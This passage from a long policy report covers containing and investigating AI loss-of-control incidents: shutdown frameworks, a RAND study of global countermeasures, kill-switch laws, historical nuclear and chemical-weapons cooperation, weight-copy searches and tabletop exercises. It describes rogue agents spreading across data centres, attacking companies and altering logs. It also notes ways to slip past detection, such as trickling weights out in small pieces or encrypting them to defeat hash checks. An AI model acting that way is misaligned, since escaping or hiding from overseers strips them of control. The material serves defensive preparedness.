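- Class 1 restricts critical infrastructure. Governments close groups of data centres, cut parts of the network or disable autonomous robots.
- Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure widely, including electricity. It would probably harm billions of people through the loss of food, water and medical care, so Gruetzemacher reserves it for cases in which humanity is about to lose control of its future.

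Within each class, the method depends on the kind of incident. For accidents, the framework recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically when a system passes a set limit and are quick to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading after a steep fall, and nuclear reactors shut themselves down when a reading leaves the safe range. For a system that works against its operators, the framework recommends escalation, in which officials authorise each step at a higher level than the last and keep it in force until someone has verified that the danger is over.

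The framework separates containment from "threat neutralization", which means removing the cause before anyone lifts the restrictions. The coalition against Conficker never managed this, so it had to keep blocking addresses. For an AI accident, removing the cause may only require switching off the mechanism that let several systems reinforce one another's behavior. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting machines in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers check them.

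Gruetzemacher argues that governments and firms could install circuit breakers now with little political difficulty. That is probably true of a limit on how many machines one agent may rent, but it is less obvious for larger systems. In January 2016, China introduced a breaker that closed its stock markets for the rest of the day if prices fell 7%. It closed the markets twice in the first four days, and the regulator then suspended it because traders had apparently rushed to sell before it took effect. A breaker also responds only to sudden changes, so it would not help with one of the framework's examples, in which people come to depend on AI over years.

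Under the framework, a damaged breaker would also disconnect by default. This is sensible for a laboratory's test machines, but not for an AI system that balances an electricity grid, unless engineers can take over immediately.

The framework leaves out detection and verification, although its recommendations depend on them. A duty officer who sees agents on an outside network has to choose between a quick reset and sustained escalation before anyone knows whether the agents are resisting. Class 2 requires extremely high confidence that the threat is real, and Gruetzemacher concedes that such confidence may not come quickly. Officials could begin with measures that are easy to reverse and leave them in place until someone has checked the cause. This would interrupt service for some hours even if the incident proved to be an accident, but it would keep officials from restoring the system's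 access too early if it did not.

Leaders can follow the framework's advice on resilience without making such a judgement. When a hospital can work on paper for two days, or a city has spare power, a shutdown harms fewer people and leaders can order it on weaker evidence. These preparations also help in a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, which makes them easier to pay for.

### Vermeer's three last resorts

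*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, tests the assumption that a powerful country could stop a rogue AI by itself if everything else failed. In its scenario, an AI system has spread around the world and threatens human survival or the continuity of the US government. The study considers only measures with global reach that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

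| Option | What it would do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear explosions in space would damage electronics on the ground | Highly uncertain effect, vast damage to power and communications, and a risk of nuclear war; probably not viable |
| Global internet shutdown | Cutting connections would hinder the system from spreading and coordinating | Formidable barriers and severe harm to society; unlikely to be fully effective |
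| Specialised AI tools | Programs would compete with the rogue system for computing power, or find and delete it | More targeted, but speculative; the tools might themselves escape control |

The pulse would look like the start of an attack to other nuclear powers, which might respond with their own weapons. It could also destroy equipment people would need to fight what remained of the system. Vermeer finds that cutting the power to a group of data centres would probably be better where responders can identify particular targets.

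A global internet shutdown would be hard to coordinate. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer estimates that disconnecting the exchange points would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous agreement between countries. Even a successful shutdown would only hold the system back, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

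The AI tools are the least developed option. Gruetzemacher thinks they would be more useful for removing a system that has already been contained than for containing one, because they would take too long to deprive it of machines and power. He adds that a program built to hunt a rogue system might need as much freedom as that system. A government that released such a program could then have to control it as well.

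Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against a system that has spread worldwide, and that countries should plan together before a crisis and concentrate on preventing one. The study is preliminary and depends on judgement, since nobody can test a global shutdown. Gruetzemacher was one of its two named peer reviewers, so the agreement between the two works is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. The study deliberately leaves out local measures, such as dividing a network or cutting power to one data centre, so its conclusions do not apply to them. Responders would use these local measures first.

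### Should the law require an off switch?

If late measures work so poorly, it seems natural to build in a way to stop a system early. The EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to have a "stop" button or something similar that lets people halt them. A 2024 California bill would have gone further by requiring developers of the largest models to be able to shut down every copy under their control. The governor vetoed it, mainly because the bill covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. California's later law, SB 53, has no shutdown requirement.

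*Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, an online essay, presents kill switches as "democratic leverage". A law requiring them could give officials who answer to voters a say in a decision that a firm's managers now make. It would also make each firm find out where copies of its system are running and rehearse stopping them, which is useful even if no official ever orders a shutdown.

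Critics object that a switch is also a target. In August 2025, after Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about possible hidden controls in its chips, the company argued publicly that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers. It had a commercial reason to say so, but the danger is real. Suppose each of 100 data centres has a switch with a 1% chance a year of going off by accident or through an attack. The chance that at least one does so in a year is

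1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Requiring two independent people to approve the shutdown reduces this risk to about 1%, if each has a 1% chance a year of wrongly approving one and both errors must coincide. But if each can be reached within an hour only 90% of the time, both can be reached 81% of the time, so the switch would be unusable within that hour in about one in five real emergencies.

A switch that works across borders also raises the question of who would control it. China is unlikely to buy chips that the US government can turn off, and European hospitals would have reason to worry about a service that a foreign president could end. A switch controlled by one government might be fast, but other countries would respond by buying equipment without one, so it would gradually cover fewer machines.

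Developers who publish model weights have a different objection. They fear that the law could make them responsible for copies they cannot stop, which would amount to a ban on publishing. The California bill addressed this by covering only copies under the developer's control. That was fair to developers, but it excluded all other copies, which a shutdown switch could not reach anyway.

There is a strong case for requiring developers to be able to stop every copy of a system they run within a stated time, and to prove it in regular tests. Large computing providers should also be required to be able to suspend an account on a confirmed request. Each company would operate its own switch, and the government of the country where the machines are located could order the company to use it. This adds little risk, since firms can already turn off their own machines, and it would deal with an incident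 like the one at OpenAI in July. The case for building switches into the chips themselves is much weaker until someone shows that they can be made secure and that more than one country would trust them.

Even with such rules, judging by Conficker, a shutdown across many countries will work nearly everywhere but fail in one or two places that the organisers have missed or cannot persuade. They may not notice the failure, because a long list of successes makes the job look finished. The first sign would be a missing confirmation in the convener's record. In the four-country case, the record might show that B's provider reported its machines off at 15.10, but show only the time of the request for C.

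## Giving and accepting help on another state's territory

If the provider in C cannot find the agents on its machines, the firm's engineers in A are the people most likely to find them. They might have to work inside a data centre in C, on disks that also hold other customers' files, and C would have to let them in. Governments have faced similar decisions over uranium, chemical weapons, a fallen satellite and trapped sailors. In several of those cases, they took much longer to agree on the work than to do it.

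| Emergency | Time to reach agreement | Time to do the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite Kosmos 954, Canada, 1978 | Less than a day | Nearly 9 months | Searchers found about 0.1% of the reactor's fuel |
| Project Sapphire, Kazakhstan, 1994 | 13 months | 6 weeks | About 600 kg of uranium left the country |
| Submarine *Kursk*, Barents Sea, 2000 | 4 days | 5 days | Nobody survived |
| Vinca reactor, Serbia, 2002 | 11 months | 8 days | Fresh fuel left; used fuel stayed until 2010 |
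| Ship *BBC China*, Mediterranean, 2003 | A few weeks at most | Days | Inspectors missed one container |
| Submersible AS-28, Pacific, 2005 | About 1 day | About 2 days | All seven crew lived |
| Chemical weapons, Syria, 2013–14 | 5 weeks | 9 months | Declared stock left; undeclared chemicals probably stayed |

### Uranium in Kazakhstan

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium remained at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan. Soviet engineers had intended it for submarine reactors, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire* (1995), someone with limited knowledge could have made 20 bombs from it, and a skilled designer 50. The plant had locks, gates and guards with dogs, and Iran apparently knew about the uranium.

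Kazakhstan asked the United States for help. *Project Sapphire* (Kassenova 2022) recounts that the plant's director quietly approached American diplomats in September 1993 and in December sent them a note stating the amount and enrichment of the uranium. Washington asked for details at once but then did nothing for a month, because it was busy with Ukraine and North Korea and nobody had ever planned such an operation.

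Kazakhstan's consent covered the work on the ground, but the aircraft also had to cross Russia, which might have claimed the uranium. Vice-President Al Gore wrote to the Russian prime minister to inform him of the plan, without asking for permission. Kazakhstan's president telephoned Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, who promised not to interfere. Before that, a junior official at Russia's atomic energy agency had asked for a share of the money. If the Americans had treated his request as Russia's position, they might have spent months bargaining with him.

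President Bill Clinton gave the order on 7 October 1994, and three transport aircraft left the next day. According to DTRA's *Project Sapphire After Action Report*, a declassified Pentagon review, the 31-person team worked twelve hours a day, six days a week, to move the material from 1,032 containers into 448 stronger ones. Because the order came late, the flight home slipped from early November into the winter, and bad weather then delayed the aircraft for several more days. Two of the five aircraft that the Pentagon had assigned to the flight never arrived, and the duty officer did not know about the assignment.

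The Americans wanted secrecy because thieves might otherwise reach the plant first. An official who ran the project told the Manassas Journal Messenger (*U.S. team assesses unsafe fuel from ex-Soviet country*) that too many people knew about it by the end of the summer. But secrecy also made the work harder. For the first week, the night staff at the Pentagon office meant to support the team had never heard of the project. Even so, some team members telephoned home on ordinary lines and discussed classified details in their hotel. A search for stolen model weights could have the same problems if a data centre's night manager turned the engineers away because nobody had told him about the search, or if other guests at their hotel learned why they had come.

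The US Energy and Defense departments paid for their own parts of the operation, and the State Department paid the plant for the uranium. Kazakhstan received some of the compensation as medical supplies, vehicles and computers. Kassenova adds that Kazakh officials later told the Americans about other dangers, including used reactor fuel containing tons of plutonium. One good experience with foreign help may therefore lead a host to reveal problems that outsiders didn't know to ask about.

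### Who pays

A research institute at Vinca, near Belgrade, held 48 kg of highly enriched uranium in fresh reactor fuel, which a thief could have handled safely. It also held more than two tons of used fuel, which was more dangerous to the surrounding area than to the rest of the world. The United States asked for the fresh fuel to be removed. The Serbian government wanted help with the used fuel, and the fresh fuel was its only leverage.

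*Project Vinca* (Bleek, 2003) describes the negotiations. In February 2002, American officials offered $700,000 for the fresh fuel but were instructed not to negotiate over the rest. They left after two days without an agreement. Within days, an official of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private organisation in Washington, came to Belgrade and promised money for the used fuel, and the Serbian science minister agreed in principle. NTI had taken five days to approve its contribution of up to $5 million, according to RFE/RL.

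The State Department announced that the US government had lacked the authority to pay for the used fuel. Bleek found reasons to doubt this. Money from the fund that paid for the operation could legally be spent despite any other law, and one official told him that the government could have paid for the fuel, though probably not as fast. Other officials had not wanted to set a precedent. Private money therefore made up for official caution and slow procedure, and perhaps not for a lack of legal authority. In an AI emergency, a foundation or an industry fund could also fill such a gap, but a government that wants to be sure of the money should approve a reserve beforehand and name the official who can spend it.

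The parties settled the final terms over dinner on 15 July 2002, editing the text on the restaurant owner's computer. The packing took 20 hours. On 22 August, 1,200 guards and two decoy convoys protected the fuel on the one-hour drive to the airport, and a transport aircraft took it to Russia. The US government spent nearly $3 million, according to a State Department statement published by the Acronym Institute. The IAEA managed the work on the used fuel and added about $2 million to NTI's contribution.

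A year later, the IAEA had spent about $500,000, and the United States had not yet held the donors' conference it had promised. The used fuel did not leave Serbia until 2010. NS Energy reports that this second removal cost $25 million, of which Serbia itself pledged $11 million. Another government in Serbia's position might keep what the other side wants until the money arrives. For example, if C had seized a copy of the firm's model weights, it might refuse to delete or return them until A had paid to clean the infected machines.

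On 24 January 1978, the Soviet satellite Kosmos 954 broke up over northern Canada and scattered pieces of its nuclear reactor. American trackers had watched it lose height for weeks. When the United States asked about it, the Soviet Union said privately that the satellite carried a reactor but that there was little danger. It did not warn Canada. On the day of the breakup, Canada accepted American searchers and aircraft. It declined a Soviet offer of specialists and asked instead for facts about the reactor, which would have been more useful because searchers need to know what they are looking for. Canada later complained that the Soviet answers were late and incomplete, and it had to seek payment afterwards.

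The search covered about 124,000 square kilometres and lasted until October. Searchers recovered about 65 kg of debris, including one fragment radioactive enough to kill anyone who stayed close to it for a few hours. Most of the fuel had probably spread as particles too fine to collect.

A 1972 treaty made states liable for damage their satellites cause on the ground, regardless of fault. Canada's costs came to nearly C$14 million, of which it claimed about C$6 million for spending beyond its normal budgets. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million without admitting liability. Even with the treaty, Canada waited three years and recovered about a fifth of its costs. No comparable treaty covers AI, so D's hospital would have to sue the firm or rely on A's goodwill.

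### Two accidents at sea

Explosions sank the Russian submarine *Kursk* in the Barents Sea on 12 August 2000, with 118 men aboard. Britain and Norway offered help once the accident became public on 14 August. Russian rescue craft repeatedly failed to attach to the escape hatch, and Russia accepted the offers on 16 August. Norwegian divers opened the hatch on 21 August and found the compartment behind it flooded.

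At least 23 men had survived the explosions. Russian investigators concluded that they died within about eight hours, in which case no foreign team could have saved them. But Russian commanders did not know this when they left the offers unanswered, and for all they knew, men were dying with each day of delay. They had military secrets to protect, and accepting help meant admitting that their own rescue service had failed.

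On 4 August 2005, nets and cables trapped a small submersible, AS-28, at a depth of about 190 metres off Russia's Pacific coast. The Russian navy asked other countries for help within about a day. Britain flew in a remote-controlled vehicle that cut the cables, and the seven crew members surfaced on 7 August after about 76 hours, probably with only hours of air left. If Russia had waited four days to accept help, as it had with the *Kursk*, the crew would almost certainly have died before the British aircraft took off.

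The comparison makes the later decision look better than it was, since a trapped submersible is much easier to save than a wreck. Still, Russia asked for foreign help while its own ships were trying to drag AS-28 into shallower water, and it could have sent the helpers home if that had worked. A government that asks only after its own efforts fail must then wait for the helpers to travel. In the four-country case, C could invite the firm's engineers as soon as its provider started looking for the agents, though they might fly in and not be needed.

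Submarine rescue had also become better organised by then. After the *Kursk* sank, NATO set up an office that tracks rescue equipment around the world and passes requests to whoever can respond, so a country in trouble no longer had to telephone one navy after another.

### What the Assistance Convention settles beforehand

The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency dates from the same day in September 1986 as the Early Notification Convention. It supplies standard terms that apply unless the parties agree on others, so a team can leave before negotiations over terms are complete.

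| Question | Standard term |
|---|---|
| Who directs the work? | The state that asked for help, on its own territory. The helpers' government names someone to supervise its own people and equipment. |
| Who pays? | The helpers' government may work for free. Otherwise the state that asked repays its costs. |
| Can the host arrest or sue the helpers? | Not for what they do in the course of their duties. |
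| Who handles claims if the helpers cause damage? | The host, except where an individual did wrong on purpose. |
| What happens to secrets? | Both sides protect confidential information and use it only for the agreed help. |
| How do the helpers get there? | Other parties to the Convention try to ease their passage. |
| Who can end the help? | Either side, at any time, by written notice. |

No state has to accept help, and a state that receives a request only has to answer promptly. States may also opt out of the terms on immunity and claims. The IAEA keeps a register of teams and equipment that governments are willing to send, so a country can find out before an accident who could measure contamination or treat burns.

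The Convention settles the terms of assistance, so governments can no longer use a lack of agreed terms as an excuse. This is useful when a government wants help but its officials disagree about the details. It would not have made Washington answer Kazakhstan sooner or persuaded Russia to let divers near the *Kursk*.

Most of these terms would suit an AI emergency, but those on claims would need care. Under the nuclear treaty, the helpers usually come from a country that had no part in the accident. In an AI emergency, the best helpers may work for the firm that caused it. If C and D gave up all claims against the helpers and their employer, the firm could escape responsibility for the original intrusion by sending three engineers. An AI agreement should protect helpers only against claims arising from the help itself.

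### What foreign help against an AI system would consist of

The most useful help would be information from the firm's engineers. They know how their agents usually name files and leave messages for one another, so they could recognise traces that C's provider would mistake for a customer's ordinary work. They could also say what hardware the model needs, which would narrow the search to machines powerful enough to run it.

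Helpers could also identify copies of the weights using a hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Identical files have the same hash, and any change to a file changes its hash. The firm can share the hash without revealing how the model works, and providers in every country can check their disks for matching files. A thief or an agent could defeat this check by altering or encrypting the file. Investigators would then have to find a running copy and compare its answers with the original model's.

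C may also need spare machines to keep services running while it examines the suspect ones, and somewhere to store what it seizes. A disk holding an advanced model's weights is valuable, and neither A nor C may want the other to have it. A third country could store it under seal. Similarly, Kazakhstan recently offered to store Iran's enriched uranium at the Ulba plant as part of a peace deal between Iran and the United States, according to RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*.

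Much of this work needs no travel, because C can send log files to A in minutes. But the logs may contain patients' records or other customers' data, and if C's law prohibits exporting them, the engineers have to travel to C.

### Reasons to refuse

C's security service would object to foreign engineers on its networks, because they would see the data centre's defences and one of them might be a spy. They might also find something C would rather hide, such as a government project on the same machines. D has a further reason for distrust, because the engineers it would be inviting into its hospital work for the firm whose agents broke in.

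The firm might refuse to send its engineers because they would have to explain to a foreign government how the model behaves when it fails, a rival might learn what they disclosed, and a prosecutor in C might have them arrested. A's government might also block the trip if it restricts the export of advanced AI technology and counts the engineers' advice as an export.

These objections more often justify setting conditions on help than refusing it. C could name an official to direct the work, have its own staff type the commands, record everything and bar the visitors from taking files. A firm may set terms too, as OpenAI did when it limited the dates that outside investigators could examine after the Hugging Face break-in. Such limits may be acceptable if the aim is to explain an incident. They would be dangerous in a search for surviving copies, because whoever sets them could exclude the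 places where copies remain.

### Proving that nothing remains

In September 2003, American and British intelligence learned that a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, would carry parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges from the Gulf to Libya. They told the German government, which informed the owner, and the owner ordered the captain to divert after the Suez Canal, Dawn reports. Officials in an Italian port seized thousands of parts that were not on the ship's manifest. The ship had been less than two days from Libya, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya’s hand*. Each government apparently paid for its own part of the operation.

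American officials credited the operation to the Proliferation Security Initiative, a new arrangement among states to stop such shipments. Boese reports in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* that the operation was separate from the initiative and that the initiative gave nobody new legal powers. The deciding factor was the owner's consent, which let the governments act without boarding a foreign ship by force. A computing provider's consent could be just as useful, because a provider can usually suspend a customer under its own contract.

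Yet the officials in Italy overlooked a container of more advanced parts. It stayed on the ship and reached Libya in March 2004, according to an IAEA report quoted by the Mail & Guardian. By then Libya had given up its weapons programme, and Libya itself reported the container. Other parts that Libya had ordered never arrived. According to Arms Control Today's *IAEA*, the suppliers may have cheated Libya, the parts may have gone back to the sender, or somebody else may have had them. Libya let inspectors go wherever they asked, but the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) warned that missing documents limited how far the agency could confirm that Libya had declared everything.

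Syria was a much less willing host. It agreed in September 2013 to give up its chemical weapons, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes. The United States and Russia negotiated the plan, and the UN Security Council endorsed it. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals at 23 sites to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty that bans them. Syrian forces took the chemicals to the port of Latakia, and Danish and Norwegian ships carried them away. An American crew neutralised the most dangerous chemicals at sea. Syria said it could not pay, so other governments covered most of the cost. The last shipment left on 23 June 2014, more than four months late.

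The removal covered what Syria had declared. That July, Syria admitted that it had a plant for making the poison ricin, and it kept amending its declaration for years, often after inspectors found evidence that contradicted it. In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. UN and OPCW investigators held the Syrian government responsible, but it denied this. After that government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been linked to chemical weapons. The treaty lets any member demand an inspection of an undeclared site, but none demanded one in Syria.

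The removal was still worth doing, because it took away some 1,300 tonnes that the government could have used. But "all declared weapons" excludes any that the government did not declare.

Uranium is easier to check because it can be weighed. Inspectors take the opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with what is on the scales. But scales and records have errors, and 1% of 600 kg is 6 kg. Bleek cites an estimate that an advanced bomb could need as little as 5.5 kg. For the uranium in Kazakhstan, NTI's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* gives 581 kg where most accounts give 600, which may be only rounding. An article in *Transitions* reports that the team removed more than the plant had on its books. That is reassuring about the removal but not about the books, which could instead have listed more uranium than was there.

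Checking for missing material cannot reveal a leak of model weights, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. The firm can still have all its weights while a second copy runs abroad. If responders seize that copy, they learn that at least one copy got out, but not whether there was a third.

Records of data transfers are the nearest thing to a balance sheet. Suppose the weights fill a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and the connection carries 10⁹ bits a second. Copying them takes

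8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

A provider that keeps traffic records can see a steady flow of data lasting more than two hours, and responders can use its destination to decide where to look next. But an agent could send the file in small pieces over several weeks, or someone with access to the building could carry it out on a disk.

A search that finds nothing is also evidence, but its strength depends on how much of the ground the searchers could cover. Suppose responders think there is a 50% chance that one hidden copy remains, and they carry out a search that would find it 90% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that a copy remains is

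(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

A second, independent search of the same quality would reduce it to about 1%. Now suppose that 30% of the likely hiding places are in countries or companies that refuse entry. Even a perfect search of all the others leaves

(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 23%

Searching the same machines again will not lower that figure, so responders would do better to seek access to one more country than to check C's data centre a third time.

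They can also make it easy for a host to correct its list. Libya reported the missed container after it had chosen to cooperate, when it had little to fear from another embarrassing find. As with late warnings between states, an agreement could waive the penalty for a host that lists a copy before anyone else finds the copy. Otherwise C's provider might quietly delete the copy and the records of where it came from.

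The cases suggest that outsiders will most often fail by removing everything on the host's list and then assuming the list is complete. In the four-country case, the first sign of this would be in the search record. The engineers would have examined only machines in C that C's provider had named, and nobody would have compared those names with the destinations in the firm's own transfer logs.

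## Rehearsing beforehand and investigating afterwards

In an emergency, responders may not think to compare a provider's list of machines with a firm's transfer logs. People usually discover from an exercise or a later investigation that such a step is missing.

### RAND's games

Between June 2025 and February 2026, RAND ran 26 games on loss of control over AI, using five scenarios. Two concerned energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula, and the others were called Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society. In each scenario, AI advances faster than governments can regulate it, and the players have to devise an immediate response and a longer-term one. RAND's analysts recorded which issues the players struggled with, which capabilities they wanted and which plans they thought someone should write in advance.

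A RAND game usually lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report covers a different set of 26 games, about economic disruption. It lists former officials among the players, along with people from companies, civil society, think tanks and AI policy on three continents. Both sets include the Business and Civil Society scenario.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one such game, Robot Insurgency, which is not among the five and which RAND ran four times from spring 2025. Players act as the US president's senior security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players must decide whom to suspect, how to respond and how to prevent another attack. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI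 agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China had attacked, but wanted China's help to lock down networks immediately if agents had escaped, and they could hardly do both. Some measures made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and better protecting military communications.

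The players had no quick way to trace an attack or to shut down only the dangerous machines. They did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they started from the government's general list of critical sectors. All four groups asked for a back channel to China, backups for essential services and plans for targeted shutdowns. One group realised that the agents might already control the telephone networks it was planning to use. Players also disagreed about whether the public should destroy suspect robots, since people might wreck machines needed for the response.

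*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gaps among senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the three exercises, 15 to 20 officials played a cabinet whose country had funded an AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. Without agreed thresholds, they spent their time debating whether they faced a national crisis. They had to rely on the developer's account of the risks, and international negotiations were too slow to help. The scenario involved misuse, since criminals controlled the attacks, but a loss of control would raise the same problems.

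### What a game can show

PolicyEd, an educational website, gives four conditions for drawing general conclusions from a wargame. Players must find the game believable enough to act as they would in real life, and they must resemble the real decision-makers. There must also be enough players and repetitions, and the design must not predetermine the result.

Robot Insurgency meets these conditions only in part. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts, many of them junior, filled the rest. RAND withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, so the players' requests for better attribution are unsurprising. The second turn gave them a certainty that real officials might not have for weeks. Four repetitions are also very few. Even if only half of all such groups would ask for a channel to Beijing, four out of four would do so about 6% of the time. The 26 later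 games average only about five per scenario.

Running more games would not show what a president would do, because the players faced no voters, lawsuits or real deaths, and nobody in the room represented the actual Chinese government or the firm's lawyers. Rich Girven of RAND says its games are meant to improve preparedness rather than predict events.

Games are better at revealing gaps than at predicting behaviour. If a dozen people with experience of government cannot say who has the authority to disconnect a data centre, then either nobody has it or the officials who need to know have never been told. Either problem is worth fixing, even if the players would act differently in a real crisis. But a game held in one room cannot reveal a wrong telephone number, because nobody dials it.

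### Exercises that met reality

The IAEA runs small drills to check whether each country's contact point answers at any hour, and every few years it holds a full-scale exercise called ConvEx-3. In June 2025, more than 75 countries and 10 international organisations spent 36 hours responding to a simulated accident at Romania's Cernavoda nuclear plant. They exchanged warnings, compared protective measures and dealt with mock social media. Each government worked from its own emergency centre, so the exercise tested communication between governments as well as their decisions.

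These exercises made the IAEA better at passing on messages, but after the tsunami struck Fukushima in March 2011, governments also wanted its assessment of how the accident was likely to develop. Its member states added that to its job only in September. Japan's own drills had avoided the hardest case. In 2010, Niigata prefecture planned to practise for an earthquake and a nuclear accident at the same time, but the national regulator warned that this would alarm residents, so the prefecture practised for heavy snow instead.

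Britain's Exercise Cygnus, held over three days in October 2016, simulated an influenza pandemic with more than 950 participants. Its report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic, and it listed 22 lessons. The report also expressed doubt that care homes could take the patients hospitals would need to discharge. In spring 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people to care homes within a month. By June 2020, the government considered only eight of the lessons fully addressed. It had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal, and the board responsible for the follow-up did not meet for about a year. The government also kept the report secret until October 2020, so outsiders could not ask whether the lessons had been acted on.

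The government did use some of the work that followed Cygnus. Officials had drafted an emergency law for an influenza pandemic, which the government later adapted for COVID-19.

In the United States, the Crimson Contagion exercise ran from January to August 2019. Officials from 19 federal departments and agencies and 12 states responded to a simulated influenza virus from China that would kill 586,000 Americans. They were unsure which federal agency was in charge, and they found shortages of masks and ventilators. The draft report dates from October 2019, about three months before the first American case of COVID-19. The government could hardly have rebuilt its stockpiles in that time, but it could have settled who was in charge. Instead, the White House changed the lead agency in March 2020, during the emergency.

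South Korea was luckier with its timing and better prepared. On 17 December 2019, disease-control officials rehearsed a scenario in which a family returned from China with an unknown pneumonia. They worked out a method for identifying the pathogen, and in January they used it on the new coronavirus. The country had already reformed its system after an outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, killed 38 people there in 2015, so the exercise was only part of the reason it was better prepared.

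Eligible Receiver, an American military exercise in June 1997, also changed practice. Hackers from the National Security Agency broke into Pentagon networks using publicly available tools. Eight months later, teenagers did the same in the intrusions that officials blamed on Iraq. By the end of 1998, the Pentagon had a permanent command for defending its networks.

The exercises that changed practice produced something people could use, such as a laboratory method, a draft law or proof that a network was open. Cygnus mostly produced lessons for other departments to act on when they had time. In South Korea, the people who did the exercise also did the real work a month later. Recent failure also helps, because few officials who have just lived through an accident will argue that one is too unlikely to prepare for. This comparison covers only a few cases, and if a quiet decade followed a useful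 exercise, there would be little evidence that it had been useful.

### What the AI firms rehearse

In June 2024, US officials, AI firms and cybersecurity companies held their first joint simulation of a cyberattack on a critical AI system, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). In May 2026, officials from six federal agencies, congressional staff and leaders of several AI laboratories worked through a "cyber surprise" at a retreat that Sunnylands held with RAND in California (Sunnylands, 2026). Both exercises were American, so neither could test warning another country.

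*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms are also preparing privately for the political reaction to a catastrophe. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water, and many people in the industry expect a major event within six to twelve months. The executives' planning covers worst cases but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. They believe regulation cannot pass now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a catastrophe.

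OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Either firm may well run technical drills it does not publicise. Firms also have good reason to explain AI to legislators before they have to write a law in a hurry. But practising how to find the night telephone number of D's hospital would help the hospital more.

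### The no-blame rule

Aviation has the best-established procedure for investigating accidents across borders. Under Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, may each send a representative, who can bring advisers from the airline or the manufacturer. The investigators send other countries a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, publish a final one within a year.

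Air accident investigations are meant only to prevent another accident, not to assign blame or liability. Cockpit recordings and witness statements normally stay inside the investigation, so a pilot can admit a mistake without giving evidence to a prosecutor. An authority can release them if it decides the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. Police and courts may still hold a separate inquiry using their own evidence.

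The rule works badly when the country leading the investigation caused the accident. In January 2020, Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176 people, and denied it for three days. Iran then led the investigation and did not have the flight recorders read until July, in France. Its final report blamed an error by an air-defence operator. Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents, objected that the report did not explain why the operator made the error or why Iran had left its airspace open.

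### Two accounts of Chernobyl

Investigators of the Chernobyl accident also depended at first on the government responsible. Soviet experts presented their account in Vienna in August 1986. That September, the IAEA's advisory group on nuclear safety relied on this account in a report that mainly blamed the operators for breaking rules and disabling safety systems during a test. The report also mentioned a design weakness that made the reactor gain power when its cooling water turned to steam.

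In 1992 the group published a second report, which attributed the accident much more to the reactor's design. By then a Soviet commission had released its own investigation, which described a fault in the control rods. The lower part of each rod was graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons than water does. When the operators pressed the emergency button with nearly all the rods withdrawn, the descending graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, and power there rose for the first few seconds instead of falling. Engineers had noticed this effect at a similar reactor in Lithuania in 1983, but nobody had properly warned the operators at Chernobyl. Some of the actions the first report blamed them for had not been against the rules.

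The group still criticised the operators in 1992, so only its emphasis had changed. That change came after a Soviet court had sentenced the plant's director and two of his colleagues to ten years in a labour camp in 1987. Soviet engineers, meanwhile, had begun modifying the control rods in the country's other reactors to fix the fault, years before foreign investigators could explain it.

An investigation of an AI incident could repeat the mistake of the 1986 report. The break-ins during Irregular's tests began with a network that someone had wrongly connected to the internet. An inquiry that stopped there would not explain why the models went on to attack real companies.

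### What investigators of an AI incident need

Investigators first need the logs to have been kept. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare break-in, so deleting logs after 30 days would have destroyed the evidence. In late July, Anthropic found break-ins dating from April, and a 90-day limit might already have erased the logs of the earliest ones. Keeping logs for a year would cover both cases. Since agents have tried to alter logs, the firm should regularly send copies, or at least hashes, to storage that the agents cannot reach. Computing providers and victims need similar rules, because restoring a hospital's servers can erase traces of the intrusion.

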